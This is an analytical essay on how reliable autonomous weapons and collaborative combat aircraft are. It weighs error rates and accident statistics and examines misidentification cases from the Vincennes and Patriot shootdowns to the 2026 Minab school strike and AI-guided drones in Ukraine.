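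He also mentions that drones in Afghanistan were more likely than crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties, which surprised the analysts. People controlled those drones and chose their targets, so this isn't evidence about autonomy, and the missions may have differed too. But it shows that a newer aircraft with a good camera and no crew at risk can do worse than the one it replaces, and that people have to check the results to find this out.

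### Error rates and totals

Even if Luckey is right that smart weapons make fewer mistakes per attack, they could still make more mistakes altogether. The expected number of wrongful engagements is

*expected wrongful engagements = number of engagements × error rate*

where the error rate is the share of attacks that hit something the user didn't intend to hit or wasn't entitled to. The numbers in this example are purely illustrative.

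| | Engagements | Error rate | Expected wrongful engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older weapon | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Smarter, cheaper weapon | 4,000 | 2% | 80 |

The smarter weapon is two and a half times as accurate, but the army uses it four times as often. To keep the total at 50, the army would have had to stop at 2,500 attacks.

A defender of the new weapon can reply that the army would have made the extra attacks anyway, with a worse weapon. If the army would have made all 4,000 attacks with the older weapon, it should have expected 200 wrongful engagements, and the new weapon prevents 120 of them. The new weapon reduces the total if the army would have made more than 1,600 of the 4,000 attacks without it, because 1,600 attacks at 5 per cent give 80 wrongful engagements, the same number as the new weapon produces. The number of attacks an army would have made without a new weapon of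 this kind is probably the most important thing to find out about it, but nobody can observe that number directly.

There is reason to expect extra uses, because a CCA should be much cheaper than a crewed fighter and losing one doesn't mean losing a pilot. Anduril designed the Fury for mass production, with a business-jet engine and landing gear that any machine shop could make. Remotely flown drones offer some precedent. *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that they cost less per hour than crewed surveillance aircraft and that the military uses them much more. The military missed out on possible personnel savings because commanders kept asking for more flights. The Congressional Budget Office's *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* likewise finds that they fly about twice as many hours a year as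 crewed aircraft with similar missions, because each flight lasts longer.

Those are hours of surveillance, though, not attacks. The number of enemy aircraft also limits how many attacks are possible in air-to-air combat, so cheap CCAs would probably increase the number of attacks less than cheap drones for ground strikes would. Cheap CCAs could still increase the number of patrols, and with it the number of times that software has to label an unknown aircraft.

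An error rate depends on what the errors are divided by. Suppose a fleet of CCAs meets 10,000 airliners in a year and shoots down one of them, along with 49 enemy fighters. Its error rate is 2 per cent of the aircraft it shot down, or 0.01 per cent of the airliners it met. Both figures are accurate, so manufacturers and critics could each quote the one that suits them.

A commander who has already decided to attack should choose the weapon with the lowest error rate per attack. A government deciding whether to buy a thousand aircraft should look at the total number of errors, because the purchase may change how often it attacks. Lewis describes an ethical standard from the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who hold that a military may not save money or protect its own soldiers by putting more risk on the civilian population. This standard also seems to favour looking at the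 total. Civilians bear the risk of all the attacks together, so a lower error rate doesn't help them if the number of attacks rises faster than the rate falls.

### What an average hides

The formula gives every error the same weight, so a missile that hits a decoy counts as much as one that hits an airliner with 200 people aboard. Multiplying each error by the harm it does would fix this, but only if someone could estimate the harm beforehand.

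A harder problem is that errors may come all at once. In the example above, the smarter weapon made 4,000 attacks, and 80 of them were wrong. If each attack has an independent 2 per cent chance of going wrong, about 95 per cent of such campaigns will have between 62 and 98 wrongful attacks, a range people can plan for.

Now suppose that the software makes no errors in 49 campaigns out of 50, but in the fiftieth a shared fault makes all 4,000 attacks wrongful. The average is still 80 wrongful engagements per campaign. Yet someone who watched ten campaigns would have about an 82 per cent chance of seeing no wrongful engagements.

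This example is extreme, since people would presumably notice and stop the attacks long before the four-thousandth. How many happened before then would depend on how fast the aircraft act and how closely people are watching. Human errors can also cluster, as when a whole headquarters believes the same false report. But pilots don't all run the same program, so common-cause failure is a greater worry for software. Horowitz mentions a related fear, that autonomous weapons from several countries could react to one another like the trading programs behind the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

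### Accident rates

Air forces have counted crashes for decades, and their figures show how much an accident rate can depend on the choice of denominator. The American military calls an accident a Class A mishap if it kills or permanently disables someone, destroys an aircraft or costs at least $2.5 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*. Class A mishap rates mostly cover flying and maintenance, so they don't measure how often an aircraft attacks the wrong target.

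In the 2023 fiscal year, the US Air Force's uncrewed aircraft had 2.91 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, about two and a half times the rate of 1.18 for its crewed aircraft, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024). But the gap varies a lot by year and by aircraft. Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018) reports that the MQ-9 Reaper had four Class A mishaps in a record 292,000 hours in 2017, or 1.4 per 100,000 hours. The crewed figure also combines fighters with transports and tankers, which generally have fewer accidents, so a fighter could easily have a worse rate than the Reaper had that year.

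Counting by aircraft gives a different result, because each Reaper flies so many hours. The Air Force had 230 Reapers in September 2024, according to Task & Purpose. If the fleet was about that size in 2017, each Reaper flew nearly 1,300 hours on average that year. A typical wing of 72 F-16 fighters flies about 15,000 hours a year in combat, or about 208 hours per aircraft.

The table compares the Reaper with a fighter that flies as much as those F-16s. The fighter's rate of 2 mishaps per 100,000 hours is invented for illustration.

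| Measure | Fighter (illustrative) | MQ-9 Reaper (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Class A mishaps per 100 aircraft per year | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| People aboard who can die in a crash | 1 or 2 | 0 |

The Reaper has fewer mishaps per flight hour than the fighter but about four times as many per aircraft. A fighter that flew 208 hours a year would match the Reaper's mishaps per aircraft only if it had more than eight mishaps per 100,000 hours.

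An officer named Montgomery, whose unit flew the Reaper's smaller predecessor, the Predator, complained to Air & Space Forces Magazine that people judged the aircraft unfairly. His Predators flew about ten times as many hours as an F-16 wing, so people saw many crashes from a small fleet and concluded that the aircraft were "falling out of the sky". At the time, the Predator had about 6.6 accidents per 100,000 hours. At 150,000 hours a year, that comes to about ten accidents, while an F-16 wing with the same rate, flying a tenth as much, would have had one. Montgomery was right that a raw count of crashes is misleading, but a rate per hour already accounts for heavy flying, and 6.6 is still high.

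How safe the RQ-4 Global Hawk looks depends mostly on which aircraft it is compared with. Accidents and other causes destroyed RQ-4s, which are large surveillance drones, at a rate of 23 per million flying hours between 1994 and 2019, or 2.3 per 100,000, according to Acquisition Talk's *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft* (2021). The Navy had lost no P-8s, which are crewed patrol aircraft with a similar job. The RQ-4 looks dangerous compared with the P-8 but respectable compared with the Predator, although the Predator's figure also includes accidents that the aircraft survived.

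The long average also doesn't show how much the RQ-4 improved. It had only one Class A mishap between the 2012 fiscal year and the spring of 2018. Air Force Times reports that the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk all had high accident rates when they were new, and that the rates fell sharply as operators gained practice. CCAs will probably follow the same path, so it is a little unfair to compare a CCA in its first year with a fighter that has flown for forty. But people who share airspace with the first CCAs will face the early rate.

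Accident rates also leave out most of what happens to aircraft in a war. By late May 2026, the Air Force's Class A rate for the year was its lowest of the decade, even though the war with Iran had pushed the number of aircraft destroyed above the decade's yearly average. Small Wars Journal's *42 Aircraft Lost in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) cites a congressional report that American losses in that war included four F-15E fighters and seven tankers. An air force could reasonably accept more accidents from CCAs if using them meant fewer crewed aircraft had to fly within reach of enemy missiles.

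Uncrewed aircraft are safer for aircrew than crewed fighters at any accident rate, because there is no pilot aboard to die in a crash. This is the strongest of Luckey's claims, and it doesn't depend on how well the software recognises targets. But the benefit goes to the side that owns the aircraft. By Simpson and Müller's standard, that benefit can't justify an aircraft that puts civilians at greater risk than the crewed fighter would have.

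## How older weapons hit the wrong target

A land mine is a poor comparison for a CCA, but defenders of autonomous weapons can cite closer ones. Crews relying on radar screens and their own eyes have shot down an airliner and friendly helicopters, and in March 2026 an allied pilot apparently shot down three American fighters in one morning. These cases support the defenders' argument only if target-recognition software would have prevented them, which depends on what went wrong in each.

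### Mines and unexploded bomblets

Landmine Monitor, the yearly count by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, recorded 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025 by mines and other explosives left over from fighting, the highest total since 2020. About 84 per cent were civilians, and half of those were children, according to Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* reports 1,955 dead, 4,930 injured and 44 whose fate is unknown. The count for 1999 to 2024 was 165,724, Common Dreams reported.

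The percentages cover only victims whose status or age was recorded. Armies also tend not to disclose their own losses, so the true civilian share may be somewhat lower. The figures don't give an error rate per mine, because nobody knows how many mines are in the ground.

Much of the harm comes from how long mines last. Myanmar, where both sides in a civil war use them widely, had 1,891 casualties. Syria had 1,602, over 50 per cent more than the year before, because people were going home after the fall of the Assad government. Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, who co-wrote the count, calls Syria "a post-war crisis". A mine that switched itself off after a month would have spared many of those people, even with no ability to tell soldiers from civilians, and the United States has had such mines for decades. A CCA has to land within hours, so it would do better than an old minefield on this point even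 if its software couldn't tell military vehicles from civilian ones.

Smarter mines also wouldn't reach many of the people who lay the most harmful ones. Improvised mines set off by a victim's step or a tripwire caused 1,530 casualties in 2025, more than any other type of device, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says*. Armed groups typically build these mines from whatever materials they can get.

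Luckey's choice between smart and dumb weapons is more realistic for the European states that have just left the mine treaty. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines and Finland plans to start making a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the campaign against mines, thinks these governments mostly want to show voters that they are doing something. In remarks carried by The Insider, she said it would be much more sensible to invest in high-tech equipment, since the war in Ukraine now centers on drones, which mines can't stop. She seems to share Luckey's view that mines are a bad way to defend a border, though she wasn't endorsing weapons that choose their own targets.

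Cluster munitions cause a related problem. A rocket or shell opens in the air and scatters bomblets, some of which fail to explode and then lie on the ground like mines. In American tests, about 16 per cent of the bomblets from the M26 rocket failed. Each rocket holds 644 of them and a launcher fires twelve rockets, so at that rate one full salvo would leave more than 1,200 live duds. Tests can also understate the failure rate. In trials, the M85, a later bomblet designed to destroy itself if it fails, had appeared to have a failure rate of a few per cent at most. Specialists working with the charity Norwegian People's Aid then examined places in Lebanon where Israel had used it in 2006, and found a rate of about 10 per cent.

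Although target recognition can't repair a bad fuse, it can make bomblets unnecessary, because an army scatters hundreds of them over an area when it can't hit each vehicle separately. The 2008 treaty that bans cluster munitions is consistent with this reasoning. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet can detect and attack a single target, and can destroy or deactivate itself when it finds none. The governments that wrote the treaty wanted to protect civilians, yet they allowed weapons that search for their own targets. For weapons used against ground vehicles, this exemption probably supports Luckey's argument better than his school bus example does.

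### The missile that followed the wrong echo

On 4 October 2001 a Siberia Airlines Tu-154 flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk broke up over the Black Sea, killing all 78 people aboard. Ukrainian forces in Crimea were firing at target drones that day. The crash investigators concluded that the airliner had been hit by an S-200, a big Soviet missile that can reach bombers more than 200 kilometres away. Ukraine at first denied this, then paid the families without accepting legal liability. A court in Kyiv later held that nobody had proved the missile was to blame, but most experts accept the investigators' account.

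A radar on the ground guides the S-200 missile by pointing a narrow beam at the target. The target reflects some of the signal, and the missile uses a receiver in its nose to steer towards the reflection. The missile has no information about what is reflecting the signal.

According to the usual reconstruction, the drone was a few tens of kilometres from the launcher, and the airliner was about 250 kilometres away in nearly the same direction. Another missile destroyed the drone before the S-200 reached it. The S-200 then steered towards the next echo in the radar beam, which came from the airliner.

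This was possible because the radar beam keeps widening as it travels past the drone. A beam one degree wide, for example, is about one kilometre across at a distance of 60 kilometres and more than four kilometres across at 250. The S-200's radar also measures a target's speed much more accurately than its distance, and in one mode it doesn't measure distance at all. The crew may therefore have had no reading that showed the target had jumped some 200 kilometres. Exactly when the missile changed targets remains uncertain.

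Better recognition would very likely have prevented the missile from hitting the airliner, since the airliner was about six times as long as the drone and was cruising at an airliner's height and speed. Much simpler measures would very likely have prevented it too. Ukraine could have closed the airspace across the missile's full range, or set the missile to destroy itself once it had flown well past the drone.

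The S-200 went astray after launch, when nothing on the ground could easily correct it. An AIM-120 could make the same mistake whether a CCA or a crewed fighter fired it, because the missile's own radar takes over in the last seconds. Excellent recognition software on the CCA doesn't improve the missile's own recognition. The AIM-120's much shorter range does help, since it leaves fewer bystanders within reach.

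### Crews who saw what they expected

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

The ship had Aegis, then the US Navy's newest system for tracking aircraft and guiding missiles. Aegis recorded its data, so Navy investigators could compare it with what the crew had told their captain.

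| | What the ship's system recorded | What members of the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing steadily | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | Normal for a climbing airliner | Increasing |
| Transponder | A civilian code | A military code that they linked with Iranian F-14 fighters |

The investigators blamed stress and what they called "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the crew expected an attack and interpreted what they saw and heard to fit. There were also more mundane causes. The military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left his equipment pointed there. A later explanation for the apparent descent is that the system had given the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a distant aircraft that was descending. Anyone who typed in the old number would have read the wrong aircraft's height. The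 screens also showed only the current height, so the crew had to compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

The Vincennes sent radio warnings, but most were on a military frequency that the airliner couldn't receive, and the airliner's pilots may not have realised that the others were for them. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was watching the same aircraft and had decided that it was no threat.

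This is the defenders' best case. The ship's computers had the correct data, but the crew did not get it to the captain. Software that displayed "climbing, civilian code, on an airline route" might well have saved the aircraft, and it would not have needed machine learning. But the captain would still have had to believe the display over his own officers, and sometimes the display would be wrong. The Patriot air-defence system, for example, has mislabelled friendly aircraft.

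In December 2024 USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class, shot down an American F/A-18 fighter over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment had contributed (Seck, 2025, *Five minutes of chaos*).

Pilots can misidentify a target even when they see it directly rather than on a screen. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 pilots were patrolling northern Iraq, where Iraqi aircraft were forbidden to fly, when they found two helicopters on their radar. They checked the helicopters' identity electronically and got no reliable friendly reply, partly because the helicopters were using the wrong code for that area. The pilots then flew past for a closer look, identified the helicopters as Iraqi Hinds, a Soviet design, and shot both down. The helicopters were US Army Black Hawks, and all 26 people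 aboard died. Controllers in an American radar aircraft had known that Black Hawks were in the area but didn't warn the pilots.

One of the two missiles was an AIM-120, the weapon CCAs now carry. The pilots had looked before firing, as critics of autonomous weapons want a person to do.

The Black Hawks carried large external fuel tanks on stubby wings, which made them look more like Hinds, and the pilots had had little training with pictures of helicopters in that configuration. Image recognition software would probably have done better, but it could easily have made the same error if engineers had trained it on the same sort of pictures. A shared display of where the friendly helicopters were would have been a surer remedy than better visual identification by pilots or software.

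In a second report, on human control over autonomous weapons, CNA (2018) attributed about half of all civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan to misidentification. In an area with daily attacks, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. A sniper shot at a farmer in a ditch after a firefight, and a helicopter crew that expected an attack fired on a convoy carrying women and children. Friendly fire, another result of such errors, accounted for 17 per cent of American casualties in the major combat of the 2003 Iraq war.

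Recognition could prevent at most roughly half of the civilian harm in a war like that one. If 100 civilians would otherwise be harmed, 50 of them through misidentification, a program that prevented 60 per cent of the misidentifications would spare 30 people, minus any it harmed through new errors. It wouldn't help the other 50, because the attackers hadn't mistaken them for anyone else. Some were probably too close to a real target.

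Even the 60 per cent may be too high. In all the Afghan examples, what the soldiers expected to see seems to have mattered at least as much as how well they could see. Software doesn't panic, but a sickle is hard to classify at a distance, and a picture of a man in a ditch doesn't show whether he has been fighting. Planning seems to have worked better. The precautions that reduced civilian casualties in Afghanistan included studying normal civilian life in an area before an operation, and CNA found no apparent harm to the mission.

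CNA counts air defence among the easier settings in which to start using autonomous weapons. This is reasonable as a general rule, since an airliner is usually easier to recognise as civilian than a farmer is. But a single mistake can kill many people, as it did on Flight 1812 and Iran Air 655, where 368 people died in total.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

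The weapon is the best-established part of the account of the Minab school strike. *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* (Zee News) reports that analysts identified fragments from the site as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that Iran does not possess. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and as late as July President Trump said that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. But *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, according to officials, Pentagon staff knew within hours that the missiles were American.

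Most of what follows depends on those officials, who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation and would not be named. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the main American intelligence database still listed the site as a Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

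The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that the targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But images from about 2019 should have shown walls that were there in 2017. Perhaps the images were older, or nobody looked at them closely.

The role of AI is less clear. Central Command, which carried out the attack, used Maven, a system made by Palantir that combines more than 150 data sources and helps staff prepare targets. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. The work took minutes instead of hours. According to the officials, some staff relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag outdated information, though nobody has explained why they expected this. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data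 and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

The available accounts support the claim that people used AI in preparing the strike and trusted it too much. They don't show that AI chose the school or mistook it for a barracks. The wrong label had been in the database for years before Maven processed it.

The officials also blamed haste and staff shortages. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If one entry in 500 was out of date, a list that long would contain about two outdated targets. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, though it is unclear whether a review would have caught the error.

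A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States carried out the strike and that it was a war crime (AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026)). Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* identifies the crime as an indiscriminate attack and notes that the UN report is not binding. The White House dismissed the report. The Pentagon's own report had been nearly complete for months, but in October officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The investigation was officially still open. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders can't check who approved the target or what Maven displayed.

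Better recognition on board the missile would probably not have saved the school. A Tomahawk flies to a place that people have chosen beforehand. If it had carried a camera and compared the view with a stored picture of the target, the building would have matched, because the school was on the target list. Software that could recognise a playground and turn the missile away could also have examined satellite images weeks earlier, when a person had time to look into the result.

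Several targeting experts suggest automatically checking each target against public sites such as Google Maps and referring anything odd to a person, NDTV reports. Since the Minab strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and someone familiar with the work says they have already caught some anomalies. Such checks are a real argument for using AI in war, though they have little to do with who or what fires the weapon. They also create a risk that staff will assume a target has been checked when it hasn't. At the time of the Minab strike, some staff apparently thought Maven was already doing such checks.

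### The F-15s over Kuwait

Two days after the Minab strike, at about seven in the morning local time, three American F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. Iran said it had shot down the aircraft, but Central Command said Kuwaiti air defences had done so by mistake during an Iranian attack (quoted in Hindustan Times' *Kuwait shoots down US jets*). Figures from the US Congress's research service also list the three as friendly-fire losses, according to Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*. An ally therefore shot down three of the four F-15Es that the United States lost in the war. About a month later, an Iranian missile shot down one of the same pilots again, this time over Iran (CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*).

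It is less certain who fired on the F-15s. The Wall Street Journal reported that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had launched three missiles at them, according to NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*. The Journal relied on three people who knew the early findings, and Reuters could not confirm the story independently, according to Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* reports second-hand that the Kuwaitis were on high alert and declared the F-15s hostile when they appeared on radar. The day before, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port.

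A former American fighter pilot found the story perplexing. He said a pilot on such a mission should first interrogate the other aircraft's transponder, then go and look if no friendly code comes back. It isn't clear whether the F-15s had their transponders on. He thought it "pretty hard to mistake an F-15E for an Iranian aircraft" and guessed that the missiles were heat-seekers fired from behind. If so, the Kuwaiti pilot was probably fairly close.

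This case is the closest of these to a CCA's job, since it involved fighters, air-to-air missiles and many drones. A camera and a decent recognition program would have had a good chance of identifying an F-15E at that distance. But if the Kuwaitis had already declared the aircraft hostile, the program would have had to override that declaration. A CCA will often receive its tracks and labels from elsewhere too. Its designers have to decide beforehand whether the software holds fire, refers the decision to the operator or shoots when its own sensors contradict a label.

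## Weapons that already choose targets themselves

There is no public record of a CCA fighting in a war. Most of the combat record of weapons that choose their own targets comes from small attack drones in Ukraine and the American Patriot air-defence missile, whose software has been able to fire without an operator's approval since the 1980s.

### Three Patriot incidents in Iraq

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station with a small crew, and several launchers. Software sorts the objects the radar detects into types, such as aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, as John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot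 in the late 1970s.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the mission of the Patriot batteries was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, but their mission did not include shooting down aircraft. In less than two weeks they shot down two allied aircraft and locked on to a third.

On 23 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A nearby battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery, and the crew saw a missile symbol on their screen. They queried the aircraft's identification transponder and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams.

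The British board of inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered the flight paths of many models, when they should have reflected the missiles Iraq was likely to fire. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed without its crew noticing. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had poor information about other air traffic. They had also learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

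A day later, the radar of a Patriot battery south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. It is unclear how the software had classified the aircraft. The pilot's equipment warned him that a missile radar was tracking him, and he probably had only seconds to respond. He decided to fire an anti-radiation missile at the radar, apparently because he thought it was Iraqi. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. Patriot crews had worried about Iraqi anti-radiation missiles, but this American one is the only one known to have hit a battery in that war.

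After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had the batteries keep their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference caused the system to report an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only that the batteries should prepare, but because they were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired.

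The missile was a PAC-3, a version of Patriot that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. It found no ballistic missile and instead hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Nathan White. The Ukrainian S-200 that hit an airliner over the Black Sea had switched targets in much the same way. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the battalion officer for not stopping the missile after launch, which Patriot operators can do. Hawley considers this unfair and an obvious case of hindsight. He doesn't say how many seconds the officer had, but he notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew even to ask the Air Force for permission to fire.

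People took part in all three incidents, but a person's involvement is weak evidence that a person made the decision. The crew that fired on the Tornado approved a label they had little means of checking. The officer in the F/A-18 case gave an order without understanding that it would launch a missile.

### How the Army came to rely on automatic mode

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American missile defence system of the 1970s. Safeguard's designers expected it to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where almost anything on the radar would be a warhead and a mistake would hardly matter. Patriot works lower down, among airliners, friendly fighters and clutter. Hawley calls its logic "brittle" there, meaning it can't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Automatic mode also gave operators few chances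 to influence a decision, short of stopping it.

The Army knew some of this when it fielded Patriot in 1984, and its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to work through each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic. Anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft, but there were no shootdowns, and the Army was pleased with the system. It then staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and gave them less training.

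Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, so he has some interest in showing that the later accidents were predictable, and much of his account is personal recollection. Still, the warning came eleven years before the accidents, and a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

Hawley mainly criticises the Army for treating the job of watching an automatic system as an easier version of operating a manual one. The general in charge of the air-defence school described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator has to stay alert, keep track of everything in the sky, and recognise within seconds when the computer is wrong. Hawley argues that without excellent training, a crew adds so little that the result is "a de facto fully automated system". He is no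 longer sure what training would be adequate.

The Army added oversight of each decision to fire. It also began teaching operators to question the system's labels and having them practise on cases like those from Iraq. When Hawley wrote in 2017, though, it had not made training much longer. The quickest remedy came from the Air Force, which responded to the loss of the F/A-18 by taking away the batteries' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The batteries fired no more missiles in that war, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

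### Two errors in eleven engagements

Hawley counts two shootdowns of friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, an error rate of 18 per cent. The other nine engagements were against real Iraqi missiles. He calls all 11 ballistic missile engagements, although the crew that hit the Tornado thought they were firing at an anti-radiation missile. The sample is so small that, even if the engagements had been fully independent of one another, which they weren't, the result would be compatible with a long-run error rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent.

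In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared Patriot's errors with the number of flights. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot had shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. With some 60 batteries deployed, the software had millions of chances to mislabel a friendly aircraft, and the board noted that even a very improbable failure could therefore be expected.

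The share of wrong engagements therefore depends heavily on how much the enemy fires. Suppose that the software always recognises enemy missiles and that two friendly aircraft get shot down whatever the enemy does:

| | Enemy missiles engaged | Friendly aircraft shot down | Share of engagements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| Ten times as many enemy missiles | 90 | 2 | 2% |
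| A single enemy missile | 1 | 2 | 67% |

The software is equally good in every row. This arithmetic is a problem for any weapon that spends most of its time among aircraft it shouldn't attack. A CCA on patrol in a tense peacetime might meet no enemy attackers for months. Every "attacking" label its software gave a track during that time would be wrong, however rare such labels were.

The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but fit the conditions in Iraq poorly. It recommended giving operators more control, along with the displays and training to use it. Hawley agrees about the cause but is less confident in the remedy because he thinks people are very poor at supervising automatic systems.

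Both sides of the dispute over CCAs can cite Patriot as evidence. It is an older weapon in the sense that engineers wrote its classification rules by hand instead of training software on examples, but in automatic mode it also meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system. Defenders of newer weapons can fairly argue that crude rules caused Patriot to shoot down the Tornado. A Tornado is three or four times as long as a typical anti-radiation missile, and a modern classifier with a good sensor should be able to tell them apart.

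This defence doesn't work for the F/A-18, because the false track came from interference and there was no object to recognise. A cross-check with other radars might have exposed the false track. Even if it hadn't, a clearer link between "ready" and "fire" might have prevented the launch.

### Attack drones in Ukraine

Most AI-equipped drones in Ukraine still attack targets that people have chosen, much as homing missiles do. In November 2025, a Ukrainian drone lost contact with its operator and then guided itself into the target the operator had picked, probably a Russian tank. Writing in Salon, Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame describes this attack and a Ukrainian module that steers a drone over its last 500 metres.

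The Russian V2U, a small fixed-wing attack drone, goes further, at least in theory. Russia has used it in combat since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Ukrainian military intelligence took one apart and found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that anyone can buy for a few hundred dollars. The drone navigates by comparing its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, probably because Ukrainian jamming has made satellite navigation unreliable (International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians, Marking Ominous Shift*).

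V2Us recovered in late 2025 no longer had the equipment an operator would need to communicate with them. McAuliffe concludes that the V2U's makers set it up to select and attack targets by itself. That is a reasonable inference from the hardware, but it doesn't establish what any particular V2U did. Ukrainian air-defence experts say the software in some of the Russian tests only homed in on a target at the end of the flight.

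The evidence is weaker still for the ten Ukrainian drones that reportedly killed soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024. The story became public in June 2026, when the drone maker Kokhanovskyy told it to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the drones cut their communications, searched an area near Chasiv Yar with onboard software and attacked what they found. Kyiv has not confirmed the story. It has a reason to stay silent whether or not the story is true, because Ukraine's official policy forbids using AI to make the final decision.

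Nobody watched the attack through the drones' cameras. The Ukrainians inferred the deaths from what they saw through piloted drones flown over afterwards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. McAuliffe also points to reports that people had preprogrammed the drones, which makes her doubt that the software chose the targets. Many outlets have repeated the claim, but its only source is a man who supplies the technology.

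Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told The New York Times that in recent months Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in Crimea, and that no civilians had died. Russia occupies Crimea and Ukraine ran the test, so an independent count of the system's mistakes is unlikely.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

Nearly everything known about the software in the July 2026 strike comes from Andrew Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), a New York Times report. Ukrainian officers and drone experts told him that Russian operators had programmed a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, to fly to a particular petrol station. When it got close, its software chose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks.

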